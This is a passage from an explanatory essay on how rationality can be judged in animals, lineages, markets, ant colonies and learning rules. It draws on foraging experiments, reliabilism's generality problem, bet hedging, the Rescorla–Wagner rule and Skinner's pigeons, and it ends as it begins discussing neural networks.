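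The starlings' choices fitted net rate best. They had solved a problem involving both time and energy use, though nothing in the experiment suggests that they calculated anything. But energy is only a stand-in for fitness, and none of the three measures explains why the birds spent much of the available time not looking for food. Resting may be safer, in which case the risk from predators would affect whether a bird looks for food but not whether it walks or flies to get it.

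### Hummingbirds and the third flower

Kacelnik's second example is an experiment that Hurly and Oseen published in 1999. They offered wild rufous hummingbirds three types of artificial flower that contained the same amount of nectar on average. The amount was constant in one type, moderately variable in another and highly variable in the third. When the birds had two types to choose from, they preferred the less variable one. When all three were available, they preferred the moderately variable flowers to the constant ones and still liked the highly variable ones least.

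This breaks a rule economists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If someone prefers tea to coffee, offering them water as well shouldn't make them prefer coffee to tea. An animal that gave each flower a fixed value and always chose the highest would follow this rule.

An animal could break the rule in several ways without making a mistake. Berg and Gigerenzer report one explanation from Kacelnik and his co-authors: training with a poor option among the choices can lower an animal's energy reserves and so change its best choice. This seems less likely to explain Hurly and Oseen's result, because all their flowers gave the same amount of nectar on average.

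Another explanation is that the options an animal has now can indicate what food will soon be available. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed in a 2014 model that, when this is so, an animal can maximise its rate of food gain while breaking both this rule and *transitivity*, the rule that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A bird can have a large meal that gives 10 units of energy in five minutes or a small one that gives 6 units in two minutes. It can't eat anything else during a meal. If food is plentiful and it could otherwise gain 2 units a minute, the large meal is worth 10 − 5 × 2, or 0, and the small one 6 − 2 × 2, or 2. If food is scarce and it could otherwise gain only 1 unit a minute, the large meal is worth 5 and the small one 4.

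Suppose there is also a poor flower that gives 1 unit in one minute and appears only when food is scarce. Its net value is then 1 − 1, or 0, so the bird should never choose it. When the poor flower is present, the bird should choose the large meal, and when it is absent, the small one. Anyone who records only the choices will see an apparently irrelevant option reverse the bird's preference. A bird that ignored the poor flower would satisfy the economists' rule but get less food.

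*What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) describes an earlier model by Houston, McNamara and Steer in which the fittest strategy is intransitive. An animal has to survive the winter by choosing between ways of looking for food. All of them provide the same amount of food when they succeed, but they differ in how often they succeed and how likely the animal is to meet a predator. For a range of intermediate energy reserves, the best strategy is to prefer one option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first.

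Economists often object that someone with such preferences can be turned into a *money pump*. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a merchant can keep charging her a small fee for each swap until she has nothing left. Veit replies that this assumes her preferences stay the same, and that we should judge strategies for repeated choices rather than single choices. In the winter model, the animal's reserves change after each meal, and there is no merchant to exploit the cycle.

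Inconsistent choices can also result from saving time. Berg and Gigerenzer describe a shopper who looks only at the first and last items in a long catalogue and takes the better one. If the same pages were in a different order, she might choose a different item. Her method may still be sensible if reading the whole catalogue would take all afternoon.

### What inconsistent choices show

If an animal's choices break a consistency rule, they don't come from a single fixed ranking of the options as the observer has described them. Such violations rule out some simple accounts of how hummingbirds choose flowers. They don't show that the birds lose fitness, because the observer may have left out something that matters, such as the birds' energy reserves or what the presence of a third flower indicates.

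We also cannot assume that every inconsistency is adaptive. Almost any pattern of choices becomes consistent if we describe the options in enough detail. Berg and Gigerenzer point out that someone who chooses an apple on Monday and an orange on Tuesday is consistent if "an apple on Monday" and "an apple on Tuesday" count as different options. An explanation that can always be made to fit in this way predicts nothing, so anyone who claims that the third flower carries information has to show that it does.

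*Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2011) discusses two explanations for animals' apparently bad decisions. The animals may be following a rule that worked well where it evolved but works badly in a new environment, such as a laboratory. Or the researchers may have been wrong about which decision was best, because their model of the problem was too simple. The hummingbirds may therefore be choosing badly at artificial flowers by a rule that could serve them well elsewhere, or they may be choosing well even at the artificial flowers.

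Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by measuring how much energy the birds gain and spend with two types of flower and with three. They would also need to measure what a highly variable flower predicts about the nectar nearby in a natural meadow. If the third flower predicts nothing in either the experiment or the meadow, and the birds get less energy because they respond to it, there would be a good case for calling the response a mistake.

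## Should the whole process be judged, or its parts?

When we call a hummingbird's response to a third flower a mistake, we assume we can judge that response separately from the rest of the bird's behaviour. This assumption can be wrong, because a part that does badly alone may be useful within the whole.

Suppose a greenhouse has two temperature gauges and a display that shows their average. One gauge reads 3 degrees high and the other 3 degrees low, so the display is always right. A technician finds the fault in the first gauge and repairs it. The second gauge still reads 3 degrees low, so the display now reads 1.5 degrees low, and repairing one part has made the whole system inaccurate.

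A *subsystem* is a part of a larger process that one can describe and assess separately. It can be inaccurate on its own and still make the whole more accurate. The unrepaired first gauge does this because its reading moves with the temperature. Suppose it jams at 13 degrees when the greenhouse is at 10. The other gauge reads 7, so the display, which averages the two, still shows 10. If the greenhouse then cools to 0, the jammed gauge stays at 13, the other reads −3, and the display shows 5.

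Yudkowsky wrote in *Searching for Bayes-Structure* that a part's Bayesian structure may appear only in the context of the surrounding processes. For example, suppose a frost sensor is wired backwards and connected to a device that covers the dahlias whenever the sensor reads "no frost". Together they protect the dahlias properly on 80% of nights, and correcting only the sensor's wiring would reduce this to 20%.

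The remark needs a limit, because the context may account for all of the apparent rationality. The stone whose temperatures someone paired with a Bayesian's beliefs also looked rational in context, but a clock would have served just as well. A jammed sensor, by contrast, would leave the dahlias covered every night or never. Jamming or replacing a part is therefore a fair test of whether it contributes anything.

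### One event, many types of process

Choosing which part to judge doesn't settle how reliable it is. This is the generality problem, which came up earlier with the sensor that does better on dry nights than on foggy ones. Conee and Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that the problem is fatal to the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

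In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. We can describe this process as forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, or as recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. We can also describe it as identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, though here the obstruction is a pane of glass. All three descriptions are true, so we cannot use the theory to judge Smith's belief without specifying which description matters.

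Conee and Feldman want a general rule for choosing the type, so that nobody can pick it case by case to get the desired answer. The rule must also give plausible verdicts without relying on a separate judgement about the quality of the evidence. They consider several candidate rules.

Everyday categories such as perception, memory and guesswork are too broad to judge as wholes. A hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has.

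Psychology might do better at picking out a single type. The philosopher William Alston proposed that only one type is psychologically real, the function that the mind carries out when it goes from certain visible features to a belief. Conee and Feldman object with the example of a pot of water boiling at sea level. This event belongs to the types boiling water at sea-level pressure, boiling water and boiling a liquid, and physics uses all three. Smith's mind likewise carries out both a function that recognises maples from one leaf shape and a broader one that tells maples from oaks and elms.

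Another option is to use the narrowest type, which includes every feature that helped to cause the belief. This picks out a single type but leads to bad verdicts. Suppose Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have such leaves, this narrow type of process is always right, and Jones's belief would count as just as well justified as an expert's. A correct guess in mathematics would also count as perfectly reliable, because its narrow type could produce only that true belief.

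The philosopher Mark Heller thought that context determines the process type. This works when a speaker has just listed the options, such as three ways of starting an old car, and then calls one of them reliable. But people who say that Smith knows there is a maple outside usually have no list in mind. They may also be wrong about how a belief was formed. Someone who thinks that Smith only glimpsed a bird may call her belief about its species unjustified, when she actually recognised its song.

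Other philosophers reply that the problem isn't unique to reliability. Michael Bishop argues that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of it. Conee (2013) disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem*. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* discusses a related proposal by Juan Comesaña. Any theory has to explain what it is for a belief to be *based on* some of a person's evidence and not the rest, and Comesaña thinks that whatever explains this will also identify the relevant type. This may help with Smith, but it can't help with a plant lineage, which has no beliefs.

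### Does judging the total process help?

One might try to avoid the choice by judging everything that led to the result. For Smith's belief, that would include the sunlight, the tree, the window, her eyes and everything she has learned about maples.

Judging the total process mostly restates the problem. The total process happened only once, and reliability belongs to types of process. To estimate its reliability, we have to imagine running it again with some things changed, such as the weather or the tree. When we decide what may change and what must stay the same, we are choosing a type. Conee and Feldman similarly argue that if a theory assesses only the particular sequence of events, it is hard to explain how a sequence that happens once can have a tendency.

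It is also unclear where the total process begins. Conee and Feldman note that a visual process could start at the surface of the body, at the first conscious experience or at some cause outside the person. The history of an evolved or manufactured thing can go back much further, as with the key and its locksmith.

Judging more of the process prevents one kind of error. Someone who looked at the whole display would not have repaired one gauge and left the other. But the display's reliability still depends on which type of readings we count. It is always right while both faults last, though it may usually be wrong over the instrument's whole life, which includes the years after a careless repair.

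The generality problem is less serious for the proposal about rational processes than for a theory of justification. A belief is supposed to be either justified or not, so a theory of justification has to pick one type of process to assess. But we don't have to give a display or a lineage a single grade. We can report that it does well under one description and badly under another, and choose the description that suits the purpose. A grower deciding whether to trust the display needs to know how well the whole display works in this greenhouse, while a technician needs to know what will happen if she changes one gauge.

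### Bad choices that keep a lineage going

*The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory* (Lo and Zhang, 2021) describes a population in which what is best for an individual differs from what is best for its lineage. Each member chooses once whether to settle by a river or on a plateau. In a sunny generation, only those by the river leave offspring, and in a rainy one, only those on the plateau do. Offspring inherit their parent's way of choosing. Suppose 70% of generations are sunny, in no predictable order, and each survivor leaves three offspring.

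An individual does better by always choosing the river, which gives it 0.7 × 3, or 2.1, expected offspring. If it instead chooses the river with probability 70% and the plateau with probability 30%, it will be in the right place only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and can expect 1.74.

But a lineage that always chooses the river dies out in the first rainy generation. Its chance of lasting ten generations is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. If a large lineage instead sends a share f of its members to the river, its size is multiplied by 3f in a sunny generation and by 3(1 − f) in a rainy one. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these multipliers:

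0.7 ln(3f) + 0.3 ln(3(1 − f)).

This is highest when 0.7/f = 0.3/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.7. The best split matches the probabilities, so biologists call the behaviour *probability matching* or bet hedging. Over ten generations, seven of them sunny, a lineage with a 70/30 split grows 131-fold, compared with 58-fold for an even split and 28-fold for a 90/10 split.

Individuals that always choose the river have the most expected offspring, even though almost all their lineages die out, because the few lineages that survive grow so large. After ten generations, about 97% are extinct, but the rest have grown 59,049-fold. The average growth is therefore about 1,670-fold, far more than for any other way of choosing.

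Probability matching is best for the lineage only because its members all face the same weather. If each individual had its own weather, about 70% of a large lineage that always chose the river would survive each generation, and always choosing the river would be best for the lineage too. Someone who wins a prize for each correct guess about the weather should also always guess "sunny", because she would be right 70% of the time, compared with 58% if she used probability matching.

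Lo and Zhang also let individuals respond to information. If something observable predicts the weather, the best share of the population to send to the river is the probability of sun given that observation. The population then divides as Bayes' rule prescribes, although Lo and Zhang describe its members as mindless. This pattern would be hard or impossible to find in one member, because each chooses only once. An ancestor that went to the plateau in a sunny generation did badly, but it was following the best rule available to its lineage.

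### Markets of random traders

Markets are another case in which the whole does better than its parts would suggest. Economists usually explain a market's good results by assuming that each trader tries to maximise profit. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the traders with programs that named random prices.

*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes a market in which six buyers and six sellers, mostly business students, traded an unnamed good on computers. Each seller knew only their own costs, such as $34 for the first unit and $46 for the second. Supply and demand were set to balance at a price between $82 and $86. None of the students knew this price, but prices soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade for them, and prices again settled in the predicted range,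 though less smoothly.

Finally, Gode and Sunder filled the same market with twelve copies of a one-line program. Each seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer offered a random price between zero and the unit's value to it. The programs had no memory and did not learn, and their only restriction was that they could not propose a trade at a loss. Prices varied more than before but still approached the predicted level.

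Sunder found the market's *allocative efficiency* more surprising. This is the total gain from all trades as a share of the largest possible total. If a buyer values a unit at $100 and it costs the seller $40, their trade creates a gain of $60, however they divide it. Allocative efficiency was around 99% with the random traders, virtually the same as with the students. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a programming error that would explain this and didn't find one.

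This is largely because the highest bid wins. Suppose one unit is for sale and costs the seller nothing. One keen buyer values it at $100, and a very large crowd value it at $50 each. All bid at random up to their value. Someone in the crowd will bid almost $50, so the keen buyer loses about half the time. Each time she loses, half the possible gain is lost, so the average loss is 25%.

This is the worst case. If the crowd valued the unit at $90, it would outbid her 90% of the time, but only $10 of gain would be lost. If the crowd valued it at $10, $90 would be lost, but only 10% of the time. Either way, the average loss is 9%. Efficiency under these rules therefore can't fall below 75% on average, and Sunder reports that the minimum rises to 81% when sellers also make offers. The rules make larger losses less likely, even though no trader weighs the size of a loss against its probability.

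Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the ban on losses is a condition of individual rationality, since it stops traders from proposing exchanges that would make them worse off. This seems right, and the ban matters a great deal, because prices no longer settled when Gode and Sunder removed it. Sunder considers the ban so weak that it hardly differs from a rule that traders must be able to pay. On either view, the experiment shows only that a market can work without traders who maximise or learn, provided they cannot trade at a loss.

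Efficiency also doesn't measure how the gains are divided, and Sunder accepts that other market outcomes depend on the traders' intelligence. But markets can also compensate for kinds of poor reasoning other than random bidding. Sunder and the accounting researcher Karim Jamal studied markets for assets of uncertain value. Even when traders used rules of thumb that psychologists know to be biased, prices converged to the level predicted for profit-maximising Bayesians.

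### Bankruptcy as a filter

Finestone, in *Darwinian rational expectations*, argues more generally that a market can be rational even if the people in it aren't. He discusses the *rational expectations hypothesis*, the assumption in economic models that people don't make systematic errors in forecasting. If this is a claim about individuals, it seems to require that they know how the economy works or are good at statistics.

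Suppose a bad harvest raises the price of wheat. Farmers who expect the high price to last plant too much, the price falls, and they then plant too little. They could escape this cycle by reasoning it through or by studying past prices. Finestone suggests that the market could also end it by bankrupting the farmers who forecast badly. He compares this with natural selection, since it requires a variety of forecasts, forecasting methods that persist over time, and a higher chance of bankruptcy for bad forecasters. In the long run, only farmers whose forecasts have no systematic errors would remain.

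He argues by analogy and offers no formal model or simulation, though he says that building one is possible. The weakest step is probably the link between accuracy and survival. A trader might know that an investment has exactly a 70% chance of success and put everything she owns into it every year. Her forecast is perfect, but she has only a 2.8% chance of lasting ten years, the same as the lineage that always chose the river. Someone with a slightly worse forecast who risks less may outlast her, because bankruptcy selects forecasts in combination with how people use them.

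A filter may also make the average forecast less accurate for a time. If half the farmers forecast 3% too high and half 3% too low, their average is right. If those who are too high go bankrupt first, the average becomes 3% too low. If the filter eventually leaves only accurate farmers, accuracy is no longer unique to the market. The market is then distinctive for the process that selected those farmers, much as selection, rather than the plant itself, explains when loosestrife flowers.

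### Single ants and whole colonies

Researchers can give the same task to a whole colony of *Temnothorax* ants and to a single ant from it. A colony of 50 to 200 ants can live in a nutshell. If something destroys the nest, scouts look for another and recruit nestmates to good sites more readily than to poor ones.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, tested whether adding an unattractive third nest would change ants' choice between two others, as the third flower did for hummingbirds. Isolated ants changed their preference, but colonies did not. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a similar test with 26 colonies. One nest had a dark interior but a large entrance, which is harder to defend, and the other had a small entrance but a bright interior. The colonies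 split about equally between the two before the researchers added inferior decoys.

Choices can be consistent without being good, so experiments with a better and a worse nest are more informative. Science News reports a study in which ants chose among eight nests, four good and four poor. Ants choosing alone picked a good nest 50% of the time, no better than chance. Colonies did well, and each ant in a colony visited only one or two nests, so none had to compare all eight.

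Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, measured how long isolated ants and whole colonies took to move when offered a good nest, a poor nest or both. Isolated ants took longer with both available than with one, as if they were comparing the two, while colonies took less time. The colonies' result is what one would expect if groups of scouts assess the nests separately and the colony moves as soon as one group has recruited enough ants. If moving to either of two similar nests is equally likely to take one, two or three hours, the average for one nest is two hours, but the faster of two independent attempts takes about 1.6 hours on average.

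The colonies weren't more accurate than isolated ants in this experiment. They chose the poor nest in about 18% of cases, compared with about 16% for isolated ants. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) found that colonies do better than single ants when two options are hard to tell apart, but worse when the difference is easy to perceive. The comparison may also be a little unfair to single ants because, as Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik point out, a worker rarely chooses a nest alone, and selection has not shaped workers to live alone.

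A process made of many simple parts can also be inconsistent as a whole. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that a slime mould, which has no brain and chooses through many interacting parts, changes its preference between foods when another option appears. It identifies positive feedback as the main shortcut in collective decisions, meaning that the more support an option has, the more it attracts. This helps a group agree, but it can also spread an early mistake.

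### When sensible individuals mislead

Positive feedback can make a group do badly even when every member reasons well. Suppose 101 gardeners decide in turn whether to dig up their dahlias. The chance of frost this week is 50%, and digging needlessly is as bad as losing the plants. Each gardener has a private forecast that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. She can see what earlier gardeners did, but not their forecasts.

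The first gardener reads "frost" and digs, and so does the second. The third reads "no frost", but she can infer two readings of "frost" from her neighbours' plots. One of these cancels her own reading, and the other leaves a 70% probability of frost, so she digs too. She would have dug whatever her reading was, so the fourth gardener learns nothing from her digging and is in the same position. All 99 remaining gardeners dig, whatever their readings. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

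If the first two gardeners disagree, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first (assuming that a gardener with evenly balanced evidence follows her own reading). A cascade therefore starts with the first pair who agree. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.49 and wrong with probability 0.09, so the cascade is wrong in 0.09/0.58, or about 15.5%, of cases. If the gardeners had pooled their readings and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 5,000 cases.

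None of the gardeners has made a mistake. A gardener in the cascade who follows the others is right about 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% if she relied on her own reading. But a passer-by who takes 101 dug plots for 101 separate opinions will be almost certain of frost, on evidence that amounts to two readings.

Unlike these gardeners, an ant that follows a nestmate to a site still acts on her own assessment of its quality, which affects how many others she recruits. If the third gardener also followed her own reading every time, and the others knew this, she would be right less often, but everyone after her would have one more reading to go on.

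## How should a learned habit be judged?

In the gardeners' cascade, two unlucky readings were enough to mislead a hundred sensible people. An animal that learns alone can go wrong in a similar way, because its first few experiences may be unrepresentative and may also affect what it experiences later.

A *learning rule* is the procedure that changes a system in response to experience. A *learned mechanism* is the habit, association or (in a machine) network that the rule produces. Suppose a bird can visit two feeders, one with food on 70% of visits and the other on 40%. The bird tries each feeder three times and settles on the one that had food more often, choosing at random if they tie. This is a sensible rule, but about 23% of the birds that follow it will settle on the worse feeder. A bird that always returns to the feeder it happened to visit first follows a much poorer rule, but it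 ends up at the better feeder half the time. If both kinds of bird were equally common, nearly a third of those at the worse feeder would be following the better rule.

We can judge the habit by watching one bird over many visits and counting how often it finds food, but to judge the learning rule we need many birds with different early experiences. *The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, similarly distinguishes adaptation as a process from adaptation as a product. It also stresses that no learning algorithm is best everywhere, because every assumption an algorithm relies on is misleading in some environment.

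Feedback also matters when judging a habit. Bhui and colleagues call a learning environment "kind" if feedback is complete, prompt and unbiased, and "wicked" if it is delayed, partial or irrelevant. The two feeders become a wicked environment once the bird has settled on the right-hand one. Further visits will correct the bird's estimate of that feeder if it is too high, but an estimate of the left-hand feeder that is too low will stay uncorrected because the bird no longer goes there. Psychologists call this the *hot stove effect*.

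### Moving a fixed fraction of the way

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published one of the best-known learning rules in 1972. Let V be the reward an animal expects and r the reward it gets. The difference, r − V, is the *prediction error*, and the expectation moves a fixed fraction α of the way towards the outcome:

V′ = V + α(r − V).

If α is 0.2, V starts at zero and every reward is 1, the expectation goes to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 1. Braun (2020), in *Lecture 9*, says that the rule unifies decades of behavioural and computational results, although it is too simple to fit every experiment on conditioning.

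The coin counter, which is exactly Bayesian for a coin with a fixed bias, takes smaller and smaller steps. It starts with an expectation of 0.5 and moves a third of the way towards the first outcome, a quarter of the way towards the second and a fifth of the way towards the third. After 100 outcomes, it moves less than 1% of the way towards each new one. This is right if the world never changes, because an old outcome is then as informative as a new one.

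Suppose a feeder has food on 100 visits in a row and then stays empty. The Rescorla–Wagner expectation drops below one half after four empty visits, while the counter's expectation takes 101 to drop that far.

Because its steps are fixed, the Rescorla–Wagner expectation never settles. If a feeder has food at random on half of all visits, the expectation will typically be off by about 0.17, however long the bird has been visiting, which is no better than averaging the last nine visits. The counter is typically off by only about 0.05 after 100 visits, and its error keeps shrinking.

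Fixed steps can also be exactly Bayesian, under a different model of the world. Suppose the amount of food varies randomly around an average, and the average itself drifts a little between visits, with both kinds of change following the normal distribution. Once a Bayesian's uncertainty has levelled off, the best estimate moves by a fixed fraction α of each error, where

α² / (1 − α) = variance of the drift / variance of the noise.

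For α = 0.2, the left side is 0.04/0.8, or 0.05, so a step of one-fifth is ideal when the variance of the drift is a twentieth of the variance of the noise. The step size therefore amounts to an assumption about how fast the world changes, whether or not anything in the animal represents that assumption. But a Bayesian whose uncertainty hasn't levelled off would change the step size. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't do this because it stores an expectation without any measure of confidence, so it updates an expectation of 0.5 in the same way after two visits as after 2,000.

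### Blocking

When several signals occur together, the rule adds up their predictions and uses the error in the total to adjust each one. This implies that an animal will learn little about a new signal if the others already predict the outcome, an effect psychologists call *blocking*.

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, demonstrated blocking in rats that had learned to press a bar for food. Occasionally, a three-minute signal came on and ended with a brief shock. Rats that expect a shock press less, so Kamin divided the number of presses during the signal by the total for the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and a ratio near zero means the rats almost stopped pressing during the signal.

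One group had eight trials in which a noise and a light came on together before the shock. When Kamin then tested the light alone, the group's median ratio was 0.05. Another group had sixteen trials with the noise alone before the same eight trials, and its median ratio for the light was 0.45. This was almost the same as the 0.44 of a third group, which had never experienced the light with a shock.

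The rule reproduces this pattern. Suppose α is 0.2 for each signal and the shock counts as 1. After sixteen trials, the noise predicts 0.97 of the shock, leaving an error of 0.03. Eight trials with both signals then raise the light's prediction to about 0.01. Without the earlier trials, the same eight would raise it to about 0.49. The light preceded the shock equally often in both cases, so what the rats learned also depended on what the light added to their predictions.

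The trained rats appear to have noticed the light, although Kamin first suspected they hadn't. Of 153 rats that had learned about the noise, 106 were less suppressed when the light was first added, and only 17 were more suppressed. The rats could also learn about the light quickly when it was informative. In another experiment, the noise and light came on together without a shock. After one such trial, the ratio for the two signals together was 0.31, while rats that had instead heard the noise alone without a shock still had a ratio of 0.02.

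These results do not show why the rats learned nothing about a redundant light. Pearce and Hall (1980) discuss two kinds of explanation. Either a fully expected shock no longer causes learning, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, or the redundant signal itself loses its effectiveness. Work on eyeblink conditioning in rabbits favours the first, because rabbits that had shown blocking to a light later learned about it as fast as rabbits with no previous training.

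Whether blocking is good reasoning depends on how signals combine. If the effects of noise and light add up, a shock of the usual strength after both shows that the light adds nothing. If either signal alone could mean that a full shock is coming, the trials with both provide no evidence about the light, and a Bayesian would remain unsure about it. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the light a value near zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish a signal known to be harmless from one whose effect is still unknown.

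### Skinner's pigeons

In Kamin's experiment, the shock depended on the signals. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner tested what happens when a reward does not depend on what the animal does. He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed distinct rituals. One turned anticlockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

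Skinner proposed that a bird became more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food appeared. It was then more likely to be doing the same thing when food next appeared, which strengthened the habit further. On this account, the learning rule responds to an act being followed by food, whether or not food would have come anyway. One bird acquired a sideways hop, and after Skinner switched off the clock that controlled the feeding, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped.

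Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure but recorded what the birds did during each second between feedings. Four pigeons received food regardless of their behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals averaging about 8 seconds. Soon after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning or flapping their wings. As the next feeding approached, they switched to a more uniform response and usually kept it up until the food came. In all four birds, this response eventually became pecking at the wall around the food opening.

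Skinner's explanation doesn't easily account for how the pecking began. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so they were most often doing this when food arrived. Accidental reward should have strengthened this habit. Instead, the birds abruptly stopped and started pecking.

The birds' behaviour followed a real correlation between food and the time since the last feeding. When food came every 12 seconds, they typically began their final response after 6 to 8 seconds. When the intervals varied, with a minimum of 3 seconds, they began after about 2. The varying schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, and two of the birds eased off slightly around the start of this gap. If the Rescorla–Wagner rule applies to acts as well as signals, this correlation may help to explain why an accidental reward had so little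 effect. Once elapsed time predicts the food, a coincidental movement adds nothing to the prediction, just as the light added nothing to the noise.

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) found that their pigeons also behaved too much alike for accident to explain it. In the first experiment, all four birds stepped, bumped and bobbed their heads along the wall with the food opening, mostly from the first two days. But none of them pecked the wall, so Staddon and Simmelhag's result isn't universal either. When Timberlake and Lucas put the food opening in the middle of the floor of a large chamber, birds circled it, much as pigeons do when looking for food on the ground. They concluded that regular feeding brings out parts of the species' normal feeding behaviour, and that the surroundings affect which parts appear.

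Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) trained some birds to peck or turn for food and then supplied food regardless of what the birds did. They reported that pecking declined rapidly. If accidental reward were as powerful as Skinner thought, the birds should have kept pecking, because a bird that already pecks a lot will often be pecking when food arrives. However, Timberlake and Lucas cite other studies in which animals kept responding as if this still brought the reward.

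Skinner stood by his observation. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes, he says that he repeated it many times, often in lectures, and that each pigeon soon showed a ritual "of unpredictable topography", meaning nobody could foresee its form. The systematic records count against this, but a fixed feeding pattern doesn't obviously explain why his hopping bird changed its behavior, whereas accident might. When Skinner restarted the food after the bird had stopped hopping for a second time, it began walking around the cage instead.

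Even if Skinner was right, the ritual counts only a little against the learning rule. The bird used some energy hopping but lost no food. It could discover that hopping was useless only by keeping still as a feeding approached, and in a cage where hopping did matter, a bird that kept still would miss a meal.

### Working for unwanted food

A habit can also start from a real connection and outlast it. In an experiment the psychologist Christopher Adams reported in 1982, some rats earned 100 sugar pellets by pressing a lever and others earned 500. He then took the lever away and made the pellets repellent to some rats in each group by following the pellets with an injection that caused nausea. Finally, he gave the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced pellets.

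Rats with less training pressed less if they had come to dislike the pellets, but among rats with more training, the dislike made no clear difference. Psychologists call this test *outcome devaluation*, and many define a habit as behaviour that doesn't decrease when its outcome loses value.

The pressing had been well founded, unlike the pigeon's hop, because the lever really had produced food the rats liked. To stop at once, a rat would have had to combine two facts it had learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets cause nausea. A stored tendency to press contains only the result of past rewards, not these facts. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, this result doesn't change until the animal presses again and experiences a new outcome.

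Suppose the stored value of pressing is 1 and a repellent pellet is worth −1. If the lever had still produced pellets, the value would have fallen to 0.6 after the first, 0.28 after the second and below zero after the fourth. The rule would have corrected the habit quickly, but Adams withheld pellets during the test so that he could find out what the rats already knew.

This evidence does not justify calling the learning rule bad. Reconsidering the value of food before every press takes time, and something that has been good to eat 500 times will usually be good the next time. The habit fails because the regularity that produced it no longer holds, and it could fail this way even if the rats had learned from their training as well as possible.

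### The chess player's toothache

Kacelnik gives the example of a chess player who avoids a certain position because of an old toothache. Suppose he had the toothache while playing that position, which happens to be weak, so avoiding it wins him games. Is his habit rational because it works, or irrational because of how he acquired it?

If rationality requires appropriate reasons, the habit learned from the toothache is not rational, since pain in a tooth is no reason to think a position weak. Someone who looks only at results would approve of the habit. Ignoring the past has some merit here. In *Critical principles*, Bickhard (2001) objects to theories that define a thing's function by its history, because only its current state can have effects. If a second player learned to avoid the same position by losing from it, and the two players' brains are now exactly alike, they will make the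 same moves in the next game. A coach who only wants to predict those moves does not need to know about the toothache.

But real players with such different histories will rarely be exactly alike. One who learned from defeats may also avoid other positions with the same weakness, while one who learned from a toothache may avoid positions that merely look similar, including good ones. The history is therefore useful evidence of how a habit will do in unobserved cases. We also need it to judge the learning rule. A rule that creates a lasting aversion to any position that happens to coincide with pain will produce many bad habits along with this lucky one. The philosopher Fred Dretske gives history a larger role, since he holds that learning can give an animal reasons and evolution can't.

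The origin of a habit is only part of its history, however. Mutations are accidents too. A copying error may have started the loosestrife's flowering date, but the date is more than luck because selection kept it. Staddon and Simmelhag draw the same parallel for learning, with one set of principles for how new behaviour arises and another for how reinforcement eliminates some of it. Suppose the player began avoiding the position because of his tooth, but would have gone back to it if he had lost games by avoiding it. His results then help to maintain the habit, so even though it began by accident, it now tracks the weakness of the position.

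A chess player who has learned to avoid a position needs to be able to find out if he is wrong. Bickhard argues that a system can use an error to guide its learning only if the system itself can detect the error; detection by an observer isn't enough. A player who never enters the position gets no evidence about it, just as a bird that has stopped visiting the better feeder gets no evidence about that feeder. If a new discovery in opening theory made the position strong, he might go on avoiding it for the rest of his life. His coach could have him play it in a few dozen practice games, some with the new moves and some without, and see whether he starts to choose it when it wins.

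## Do trained neural networks update their predictions rationally?

Researchers can test an artificial neural network by running it again on the same input, much as a coach can test a chess player's habit by having him replay a position. They can also look inside the network. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through many simple calculations, which depend on adjustable numbers called *weights*. A *large language model* is a big network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Most are *transformers*, a design in which the calculation at each token can use all the tokens before it.

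Such a network's predictions can change in two ways. During *training*, a program repeatedly compares the predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the predictions still depend on the input. The network often does a task better if the input contains a few examples of it, an effect researchers call *in-context learning*.

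Training is a learning rule, and the network is the learned mechanism it produces. The network also learns in a sense, so we can ask whether both training and the network respond well to evidence.

### Inferring the kind of document

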